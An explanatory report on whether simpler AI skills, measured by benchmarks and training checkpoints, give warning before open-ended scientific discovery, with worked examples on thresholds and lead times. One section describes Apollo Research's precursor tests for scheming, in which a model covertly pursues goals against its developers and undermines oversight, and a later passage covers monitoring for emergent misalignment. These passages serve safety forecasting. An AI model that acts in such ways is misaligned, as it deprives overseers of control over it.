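# Which AI skills come before open-ended scientific discovery, and how much warning they give

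## What open-ended discovery means and what a precursor skill would be

Open-ended discovery is research in which an AI system chooses a question, finds an answer that is new to its field and establishes that the answer holds, without people supplying a method or a score to aim for. A precursor skill is a simpler, measurable ability that passes a set threshold before open-ended discovery arrives, reliably enough for someone to act on the warning. Developers and governments would like a few such skills to watch. Whether any exist is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a discovery and where the threshold is set.

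Most of the systems in this report are built on a language model, a program that computes how likely each possible next fragment of a text is. It writes by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights that developers set during training. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) points out that these weights stay fixed while the model works on a task. Anything the model learns during the task therefore has to be kept in the text it is working from or stored outside the model. An agent is a language model with tools and software that let it act over many steps, for example by searching the literature, writing and running code, reading the output and trying again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with each other and with people.

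One reason to want warning is that an AI system that makes discoveries about AI could help build its successor. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, describes this loop as an objective that some developers pursue, and adds that the loop can sustain itself only if grading is automatic. In remarks reprinted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, argued that methods that work on famous mathematics should work on anything with a definite test, and that making better AI has definite tests. The other reason is that discoveries in fields open to misuse, such as cyber attack or the chemistry and biology behind weapons, could do harm before anyone has a defence ready. Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that early awareness gives people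 time to study a risk and build safeguards, and AI companies have written capability thresholds into their safety policies for a similar purpose.

### Three kinds of success

News of "AI discovery" runs together three achievements that differ in how much people supply beforehand. A piece of notation from Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, helps to keep them apart. They write an ordinary task as

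$$Q = (P, R, G, T, V)$$

where $P$ is the problem, $R$ its representation (the variables and terms that express it), $G$ the objective, $T$ the tools and $V$ the evaluator that decides whether an answer is acceptable. In an ordinary task people hand over all five. In discovery, any of them may turn out to be wrong and need replacing. A representation that leaves out the variable that matters cannot yield the right explanation, however hard a system searches inside it.

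When an agent improves a score, such as by making a program run faster or fitting a formula to data, all five are fixed. The result can be new and valuable, and Yang and colleagues allow for that. But an agent can score well with little understanding. *EurekaBench* (2026) gives agents initial observations and has them run experiments to find the underlying mechanism. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 47.4% on predictive accuracy, against 48.8% for the human reference, but 29.4% on scientific insight, against 69.7% for the mechanisms that people had found. Judged by accuracy alone, the model would seem to have caught up. This reference calls research-like work a scored task if it has a number to improve or a known answer to reach.

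A posed open problem is a question that people have stated but not yet solved. There is no answer key, but progress is often easier to judge than one might expect. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 such problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because they are very hard to solve but their solutions are comparatively easy to check. A verifier is any procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right, such as a proof checker, a scoring program or a laboratory experiment.

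The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out, is the best-known case. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof was harder than nearly everything that scientists call a discovery, but finding it was not open-ended discovery, because Riemann had supplied the question and a computer could check the answer using Lean. Alpöge also steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof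 of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, emphasizes that guidance and concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone. His objection is about autonomy, not the difficulty of the result. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, proposes a scale of scientific autonomy that runs from level 0, where AI only performs calculations on request, to level 5, where it identifies important problems, invents concepts and methods, and needs no human intervention. The scale does not measure importance, he says, because a level 3 system, confined to a question that people set, could still find something major, and the results of a level 5 system could be minor or wrong. A test that predicts when AI will solve hard problems may therefore be no use for predicting when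 it will work autonomously.

The term "open-ended" is often used loosely. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) calls a task open-ended when no objective metric exists to judge progress or the value of a result. Du and Chung gave their agents the main research question of a published paper, withheld its findings and counted how many the agents found again. Amayuelas and colleagues use the term more strictly. They divide science into answering given questions and coming up with good ones, and reserve "open-ended" for agents that choose what to investigate themselves. The definition at the head of this section follows the stricter sense because choosing a question takes judgment, and a test that supplies the question cannot measure that judgment. Du and Chung's agents therefore don't meet the definition, however good their findings. Du and Chung also found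 that, even with the question given, their agents spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers find unpromising.

### The research cycle as a list of candidate skills

If a simpler skill comes before discovery, it is natural to look for it among the steps of research. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides research into four stages, which are observing and forming hypotheses, planning and running experiments, analysing results, and a last stage of synthesis and validation. A finer division suits the evidence better, because many tests isolate a single step. Its six steps are choosing a question, proposing a hypothesis, designing a test, running it, interpreting the result, and checking it.

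One of Du and Chung's tasks shows what each step involves. The question was whether a program that had learned to play a box-pushing puzzle makes plans. Someone first had to decide that this was worth asking. A hypothesis might be that certain patterns of activity inside the program represent moves it has yet to make. To test that, a researcher could alter those patterns and see whether the moves change. Running the test requires working code. The result would be hard to interpret, since the moves might change only because the alteration broke something. To check the result, someone, preferably with no stake in it, would repeat the test on other puzzles and other copies of the program.

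AI systems may not acquire research skills in the order that a project uses them. King's scale puts the choice of important problems at the top, as does a five-level scale in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search. Both scales rank how much people hand over to the machine, so they aren't evidence about which ability appears last. *ASI-Bench* (2026) offers a little evidence. When agents had to select their own methods and construct the research workflow themselves, the best system scored 51.60 and no other system passed 50. The benchmark's analysis found that the main difficulty was turning a method into a complete procedure, rather than choosing the method.

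A system can also appear to cover a step while people do the hard part of it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes agents that rerun an analysis to improve an internal metric from agents that revise a hypothesis against an outside measurement or an independent checker. Both kinds run in a loop without help, but only the second involves much scientific judgment. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes asking who chooses a system's objective, who chooses the next experiment, who carries it out and recovers from faults, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. It warns that a figure for hours of unattended running can hide the human work before and after. Breadth matters too. Adam, an early robot scientist, went from hypothesis to experiment to revised belief on its own, but only within a narrow part of yeast genetics.

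### Component, correlate, prerequisite, precursor

Each of the six steps is a component skill, meaning an ability that research uses. An AI system may not need every component skill before it can make discoveries. Handling glassware is a component skill in chemistry, for example, but an AI system could settle a chemistry question while people do all the pipetting.

A correlate is a score that tends to be higher in models that are better at discovery. Many scores are correlates, because more capable models tend to do better at most things. Scores on an organic chemistry exam might closely track research ability across fifty models and still give no warning, if both jump in the same release.

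A prerequisite is an ability without which the target is impossible. It has to come first, but it may come far too early to be useful as a warning. Reading is a prerequisite for most research, and language models could handle text for years before anyone credited one with a discovery.

A skill is a precursor if AI systems reliably reach a threshold on it before they reach the threshold for open-ended discovery, with enough time in between for someone to respond. The skill doesn't have to be part of discovery or a cause of it, just as a falling barometer precedes a storm without causing it.

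Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has done the most to define the idea. Its researchers Pistillo and Stix define precursory capabilities as the smaller, preliminary capabilities a model needs before it can gain more advanced ones. They call them "but for" skills because the action would be impossible without them, and they took the idea from event-tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how nuclear plant accidents could unfold. In their illustration, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, which takes skill with tools, which takes good hand-eye coordination, and before any of that the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. Such skills form a gradient of causally linked steps that ends in a high-impact capability, one that could put society at large at risk. Their worked example for AI is scheming,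 the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the developers intended. A model cannot reason about the need to undermine other people's oversight until it can reason that other people can affect it. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes using these steps as early warning signs and as finer triggers for companies' safety commitments.

By the distinctions above, this defines a prerequisite, in the hope that it will also serve as a precursor. It might not, for two reasons. First, causal necessity fixes the order of two abilities but not the time between them, so the earlier ability might appear years before the target or in the same model. Second, it is hard to establish that a skill is necessary, because a system may be able to reach the same result another way. For example, a system with a verifier that can quickly check ten thousand hypotheses can propose mostly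 bad ones, and might reach a result without ever doing well on a test of hypothesis quality. This approach is impractical in a field where each check takes a month in the laboratory. So a skill may be a true prerequisite for discovery in biology but unnecessary in parts of mathematics.

### Why "comes first" depends on the pass mark

Suppose one developer releases a model every six months, and researchers give each model two tests. One scores the hypotheses the model proposes. The other scores replication, which means rebuilding a published result from the paper's description alone. The figures here are invented.

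| Months since first model | Proposing hypotheses | Replicating papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% |
| 6 | 42% | 14% |
| 12 | 52% | 30% |
| 18 | 57% | 52% |
| 24 | 59% | 71% |
| 30 | 62% | 85% |

With a pass mark of 50% on both tests, models pass the test on hypotheses at month 12 and the test on replication at month 18. With a pass mark of 60%, they pass the test on replication at month 24 and the test on hypotheses at month 30. The order reverses even though the models and their scores are the same. No pass mark is the natural choice, because 50% on one test has no fixed relation to 50% on another. A claim that one skill precedes another is therefore incomplete without the tests and pass marks used.

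Now suppose that the first open-ended discovery comes with the model of month 24, and that a pass on the hypothesis test is supposed to mean "discovery within fifteen months". Lead time is the time between the precursor test passing its threshold and the discovery it was meant to predict. With a threshold of 50%, the test passes at month 12 and gives a lead time of a year. With a threshold of 60%, the discovery arrives while the test score is still 59%. This is a miss, which means the target ability arrives before the precursor test passes its threshold. With a threshold of 40%, the test passes at month 6, and the fifteen months end at month 21 without a discovery. This is a false alarm, which means the test passes but the target ability does not follow in the stated period. The same test on the same models can therefore give a year's warning, no warning or a false alarm, depending only on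 the threshold.

Open-ended discovery needs a pass mark, just as the precursor skill does. The mark could be one discovery in a thousand attempts, a discovery in half of them, or discoveries in several unrelated fields. AI might reach these marks years apart, so a test can give early warning of one and come too late for another. Anyone who sets the marks after seeing the scores can make almost any skill look like a precursor. The fair procedure is to fix the tests, the marks and the period beforehand, and later to run a back-test, which checks whether the earlier test would have predicted the later result. When Apollo Research back-tested its own precursor tests for scheming, in *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), the rates of misses and false alarms varied with the pair of thresholds it chose.

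## Experiments on the order in which models learn skills during training

It is easiest to see whether one skill comes before another during training, because researchers can test the same model repeatedly as it improves. A language model gets most of its basic abilities in pretraining, which teaches it to predict text. Researchers measure progress by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model has processed. A few developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training. Anyone can use these to set a pass mark for each of two skills and see which one the model reaches first.

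### Why skills might arrive in an order

A model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly during training, yet particular abilities often appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that knowledge and skills come in discrete units, which a model either has or lacks, and that the units useful for the most predictions come first. If $k$ is a unit's rank by usefulness, they assume that the share of predictions that use it is

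$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly usefulness falls off. They tried this on a toy problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask gave a small network a string of zeros and ones and asked whether three particular positions held an odd or an even number of ones. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the tenth most common subtask came up about a twenty-fifth as often as the most common one. The network learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average over all 500 was a smooth curve. Real text is messier. In Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that they draw on several units at once.

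On this account, a common skill comes before a rare one even if the two are unrelated. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, instead looked for skills that help a model learn other skills. Their skill graph has an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model needs no more data to learn B from an even mix of both skills' data than from B's data alone. For example, a model got better at writing questions in Spanish when three quarters of its training went to writing questions in English and answering questions in both languages.

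An arrow from A to B means that learning A helps a model learn B in fewer steps, but the model may not need to learn A first. When Chen and colleagues taught a model to add, it learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps if it also practised the tens digit, even though working out the ones digit doesn't require the tens digit. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) likewise found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn parts of arithmetic in parallel or in orders that people would not use. The graph also depends on how researchers divide up the skills. Chen and colleagues found 97.4% of the possible arrows when they treated types of instruction as skills, but 3.9% when they treated sources of legal text as skills. The usual steps of a research project might be an equally poor way to divide up skills.

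Researchers have not settled on one explanation for the order in which models learn skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "domino" model, in which some skills start to improve only after others have finished improving. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews it alongside explanations based on prerequisites and on how often each skill appears in the training data. The difference matters a lot for warning, because developers can change the order through the training data if frequency sets it, but an order that comes from real dependence should be harder to disturb.

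### The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of dependence between skills. Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that models learn skills during pretraining in a stable order, that this order is shared across models, and that component skills come before the tasks that combine them. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, naming a capital or translating a word, and chained some of these into 38 composite tasks. They tested checkpoints from four model families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, over up to the first trillion tokens of training.

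A task emerges at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a fixed mark. Write $t^*_{\tau}(m)$ for the moment when task $\tau$ emerges in model $m$, and $P(\tau_j)$ for the set of tasks from which the researchers built task $\tau_j$. The claim about order is then

$$t^*_{\tau_i}(m) \le t^*_{\tau_j}(m) \quad \text{for every } \tau_i \in P(\tau_j)$$

In words, a task emerges no later than the tasks built from it.

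One composite task is to write the "-ing" form of a verb in capitals, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING". Its components are turning "run" into "running" and turning "b" into "B". Suppose a model passes the mark for capitals at 60 billion tokens and for "-ing" forms at 120 billion. If it passes the mark for "RUNNING" at 200 billion, the rule holds. Passing it at 100 billion, before one component, would be what Liu and colleagues call a weak inversion. Passing it at 40 billion, before both, would be a strong inversion. If the model passed all three marks at the same checkpoint, the rule would still hold, but the components would have given no warning.

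The rule held in 54 of the 76 composite cases counted (71%). Of the rest, 19 were weak inversions and 3 were strong ones. All three strong inversions involved giving a first letter. The example listed for that component uses a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", whereas the composites start from single words, so the component test may have been a harder way to test the skill. A precursor test could also fail because it tests the skill in a harder way.

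Models learned the tasks in a similar order, and this pattern was more consistent than the rule was across tasks. Over 45 pairs of models, Spearman's rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means two models learned the tasks in the same order and 0 means their orders were unrelated. Copying came early in every model, followed by simple changes to strings, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge.

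But this agreement depends heavily on the kind of pass mark. A relative mark counts a task as learned when the model reaches some fraction of its own best score. With relative marks the correlation falls a long way, though it doesn't vanish on average. These figures are for 36 pairs of models:

| When a task counts as learned | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
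| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints running | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues think the relative marks are the problem, because a weak model can reach a fraction of its own best score while still being bad at the task. That seems right, since a model that peaks at 10% accuracy would pass the last mark in the table at 8%.

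However, a fixed accuracy mark can make a composite skill appear later than its components even if combining them takes no skill. If a model gets each of two components right 80% of the time, with independent errors, it will get the composite right only about 64% of the time, so the composite will pass an 80% mark later. Composites are probably also rarer in ordinary text. The result is therefore consistent with dependence between skills, but also with differences in difficulty and frequency alone.

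Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the learning curve of a held-out composite task by comparing the model's internal activity on that task with its activity on others. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. Each prediction used the other tasks' accuracy at the same moment in training, so it was not a forecast. The simple tasks alone were a poor guide to how well a model would combine them. When the predictions used only those tasks, the typical error rose from between 7 and 20 percentage points to between 19 and 32.

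### Having the parts and combining them

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined that gap with a made-up grammar. Each prompt has separate word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many". It shows three of the four combinations of size and number on invented words and asks for the fourth on a new word. If "-or" means "big" and "-nak" means "many", then "many big wugs" should be "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the nearest example writes "wug-or-um", with the ending for "one".

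OLMo-2-7B, an open model with many public checkpoints, learned the component skills hundreds of billions of tokens before it could combine them. It could copy the word, recover each ending and reproduce the combinations shown in the prompt. Its accuracy at picking the missing combination from four options rose above chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, but it could write the answer unaided only at about 3.6 trillion. Of sixteen other training series, four ended above the accuracy criterion, one was a partial case and eleven stayed below. The Pythia models, for instance, could produce combinations they had been shown but rarely the missing one. Treating the component skills as a precursor would therefore have given a very long lead time for OLMo-2-7B and a false alarm for Pythia.

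The long wait was also due to ordinary pretraining rather than the task itself. Yang, Guo and colleagues replaced 3% of a smaller model's training text with synthetic documents containing the same kind of puzzle. After 50 million tokens, a tiny amount for pretraining, the model wrote the missing form 56% of the time, up from almost never. Direct training also changed the order of events. During pretraining, OLMo-2-7B's answers came to depend more on the requested value than on the nearest example well before its accuracy rose. When the researchers trained a Pythia model on the task itself, the two changes happened together or accuracy rose first.

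Experiments with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, also support the idea that component skills come first. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions separately, and reinforcement learning then helped the models apply one to the output of the other. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that already had the component skills needed less than a tenth of the composite training data to start combining them. But the warning could be short, because a developer whose model has the component skills may be able to quickly and deliberately train it to combine them.

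Learning skills separately doesn't always enable a model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained only on single skills collapsed on tasks that required choosing among several possible next steps. Researchers constantly make such choices, but exercises that test a single skill don't require them.

The training data can also change how early models learn these skills overall. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained small models on formal logic before ordinary text and tested them on 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks. These models reached 80% average accuracy after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than models without the logic training. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact difference is uncertain.

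### Forecasting one skill from inside the model

All of these studies described the order in which models learned skills after they had learned them. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when models would learn a specific skill, induction, and scored the predictions. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence. If a text has contained "Zorvath Quill" and "Zorvath" comes up again, the model should predict "Quill".

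Researchers already knew how transformers do this. An attention head is a part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, so "Quill" gets a mark meaning "follows Zorvath". Another head can then search for that mark when "Zorvath" appears again. The previous-token head is therefore a strict prerequisite, and Howe used its formation as the precursor.

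Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random starting points. Induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The runs formed the previous-token head in almost exactly the same order as they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the model's loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, because it detected the change while it was happening.

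A forecast needs a range as well as a date. Howe's ranges contained the true time in 15 of 15 runs held back for checking. Howe then fixed the rule and tried it on a wider network, where it was right in 10 of 10 runs, and on a different artificial language, where it was right in 9 of 10. It would have failed if the speed of training had changed, however, because halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) more than doubled the gap. Across 80 runs, a proportional rule fitted better:

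$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{anchor}}$$

Here $t_{\text{anchor}}$ is when the warning signal appears and $t_{\text{event}}$ is when the skill emerges. If the signal appears at step 5,000, the rule predicts the skill at step 5,950, within a range from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe fixed this range in advance too, and it held in all 5 new runs at a learning rate new to the study. Nobody knows why the fraction has this value.

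The most useful part of the study may be its false-alarm test. Howe set up 33 training runs in which induction could not develop, for instance by removing all repetition from the training text, and the final signal gave no false alarms. That signal required both a previous-token head and early signs of copying in the model's behaviour at the same checkpoint. Howe added the copying requirement because the head alone gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where induction was blocked in one artificial language. The head formed in those runs because it was useful for another purpose. Most proposed precursors of research ability have never been tested this way.

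Other warning signals have done much worse. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) monitored training for the point at which narrow data makes a model misbehave more broadly. In the 24 runs with both an alarm and a crossing into danger, 4 alarms came before the crossing, 16 at the same step and 4 after it, for a median lead of zero.

### From small tasks to research skills

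These experiments don't show that research skills will also arrive in a predictable order, mainly because the researchers knew in advance what each skill was made of. Liu and colleagues knew the components of "RUNNING" because they had put them together, and Howe could rely on years of work on how induction operates. Nobody knows the components of proposing a good hypothesis, and Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor inside the model. Research skills are also not nested in the way that these tasks are. Reproducing a published result and proposing a hypothesis are separate skills, and neither is a component of the other, so a rule that components come first doesn't predict which a model will learn first.

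Most of the tasks also have answers of only a word or two, while a research project may take thousands of steps. An agent that never corrects a mistake finishes 37% of 100-step projects if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and 90% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Both agents would score close to 100% on a test of single steps, so the test would barely distinguish them. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but a test of a component skill can easily stop being informative before models can do the long task.

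All of these lead times fall within a single training run. If a skill emerged on day 90 and Howe's rule applied, the signal would appear around day 76, giving the developer about two weeks' warning. People outside the company see only the finished model, so they would see the precursor and the skill at the same time. Howe also needed dozens of runs to calibrate the forecast, but a company usually trains its largest model only once.

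None of the models in these experiments acted as an agent. They answered from a prompt, without tools, retries or a verifier that could make up for a weak component skill. Developers can also improve the tools and software around a model after training ends, when there are no more checkpoints to watch.

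## What scores across many models show about the order of skills

Few people outside an AI company can test a leading model while it is still training, but anyone can collect the published scores of finished models. Hundreds of models have been scored on dozens of benchmarks, so researchers can look for common causes of the scores. If one general ability underlies nearly all of them, the order in which models pass research tests reflects little more than how hard each test is.

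### How a single ability would set the order

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, puts test-takers and test questions on the same scale. In its usual form, the probability of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question and $a$ is a slope, which sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which applied the method to AI systems, gives the simplest case: an agent of ability 4 has an even chance on an item of difficulty 4. Researchers don't set any of these numbers by hand. They estimate them together from the table of results, so a question comes out as hard if test-takers who do well elsewhere fail it.

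If scores on every test depend on a single ability $\theta$, a precursor is just an easier test, whatever its subject. Suppose a test of proposing hypotheses has difficulty 1, a test of replicating papers has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 1. A model of ability 2 would score 73% on hypotheses and 27% on replication. Models would reach 50% on hypotheses at ability 1 and on replication at ability 3, so hypotheses would come first for every model and look like a precursor of replication. A crossword test of difficulty 1 would give the same warning equally early.

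The slopes complicate this a little. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, applies the formula to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 of them. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As an example, Epoch AI gives two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Solving the formula for $\theta$ gives the ability a model needs to reach a pass mark $p$:

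$$\theta_p = b + \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Pass mark | Ability needed on WeirdML | Ability needed on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 128.1 | 138.8 |
| 50% | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| 80% | 162.7 | 152.0 |

With a pass mark of 20%, WeirdML comes first by more than ten points, but with a pass mark of 80%, ARC-AGI does. So the order can depend on the pass mark even when a single ability underlies both tests.

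On this account, lead time at a 50% pass mark is the gap in difficulty between the two tests divided by the speed at which ability rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on its scale, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. A test 0.55 units easier than its target would therefore give about a year's warning, or between ten and fifteen months across that range.

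However, nobody can accurately estimate the target's difficulty until models start to succeed at it. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks because most scores on them are near zero, where the curve is flat and gives little indication of where it will rise. A forecaster who overestimated the difficulty of discovery in the same way would expect more warning than there will be. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, has a similar problem. The difficulty of its median task is about equal to the strongest agent's ability, and the estimates for single tasks are so uncertain that its developers decline to rank the tasks.

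### Evidence for one dominant factor

How benchmark scores vary together determines whether a single ability is a fair summary of them. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next best sum, and so on. Factor analysis is similar but uses only the variation that benchmarks share.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied both to a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The main sample was 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, or 9.53 out of 12, since each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1. Zhu then used parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it is larger than random data would usually produce. The second component accounted for 0.91, below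 the cutoff of 1.57, so only the first was kept.

Zhu set the hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis, and two of the five predictions failed. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, and "work tests" are four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional or office work.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| One factor carries over half of the shared variance | Held, at 74.5% |
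| That factor follows release date, with $R^2$ of at least 0.30 | Held, at 0.505 |
| Adjusting for release date cuts its share by at least 15 points | Failed, at 14.9 points |
| The work tests form a factor of their own | Failed |
| Several factors predict a held-out work test better than one general score | Held for linear methods, reversed for tree-based ones |

The third prediction missed by a tenth of a point, which means little given that the 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. When Zhu counted each base model once, the drop was 24.1 points. The failure of the fourth prediction matters more here. Under the rule fixed in advance, the tests of handling a bank's customers and doing a programming job in a terminal did not separate from the rest, even though these tasks seem quite unlike answering graduate science questions.

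The last prediction comes closest to testing whether a specific skill adds anything to general ability. Zhu hid each work test in turn and predicted its scores. Release date and model scale explained 46% of the variation, a plain average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%. A proposed precursor of discovery should be compared with an average in the same way. If it predicts discovery no better than the average of a dozen unrelated benchmarks, people could track that average instead.

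Other data support this. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' single score also predicted a model's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, against a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks they could compare. *Messier* (2026), a large collection of agent results, used only agent tasks and a version of the formula in which every task has the same slope, and its ranking of models was close to Epoch AI's.

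### Evidence for several

The size of the dominant factor depends on which models and tests researchers include, and on the shape of the relation they assume between ability and score. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 19 reasoning tasks on a leaderboard of open models. An ordinary factor analysis, which assumes that scores rise in a straight line with ability, gave one factor with 72% of the shared variance, and that factor partly followed model size. Kearns then built a statistical model that allowed for model size and for the S-shaped curve of item response theory, and the shared variance split into factors of 41%, 36% and 14%.

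Most of that change came from the curve. Kearns got 41%, 37% and 14% with the curve but without model size. When Zhu made a comparable transformation, the first factor's share rose to 91.8%, which suggests that the general factor isn't just an artefact of fitting straight lines. The two studies cover different tests and generations of models, and they don't settle how many abilities there are.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six factor structures on more than 4,000 open models. They preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It predicted held-out answers with an average error of 0.21, against 0.23 for a general factor alone, so the separate factors improved prediction only slightly. Many of the models are modified copies of a few base models, and treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they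 are.

Among leading models, the clearest departures from a single general ability depend on which company developed the model. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half of the variance in scores. A second, borderline component combined strength on agent tasks with weakness in vision and mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in later models, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scored 166 on the general index, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the general index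 and 167 on software.

Gaps of a few points are small compared with the twenty points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but they could be enough to change which skill comes first. If one research skill depends mostly on mathematics and another mostly on software, OpenAI's models might acquire them in the opposite order from Anthropic's. A precursor test calibrated on one company's models could then mislead people about another's.

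Solving research problems may depend on a separate skill. Zhu also extracted three factors, although the rule fixed in advance did not support doing so. CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, had a loading (its strength of association with a factor) of 0.99 on the third factor and almost zero on the others. Zhu interprets this factor as physics and hard reasoning. But the next highest loading on it was 0.49, so it may largely reflect the peculiarities of one test, and the three factors were strongly correlated. A larger set of research benchmarks would be needed to establish whether the skill is separate.

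A general index can also be a poor guide to performance on work that its benchmarks don't cover. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Conversely, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its field. Such a model could therefore make discoveries without triggering a warning based on general ability.

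### What correlation leaves out

Two skills can improve together even if they are unrelated, especially when the models span many years. Epoch AI's data on time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any sensible test. Correlations among models released within a few months are more informative, but there are fewer such models and the differences between them are smaller.

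Correlation also can't show why skills rise together. Epoch AI's discussion of "Claudiness" distinguishes a "deep" case, in which one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, from a "contingent" case, in which the abilities are separate and developers improve each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both cases. Epoch AI sees weak evidence for the contingent case in Claude models, because Anthropic's heavy investment in coding did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics.

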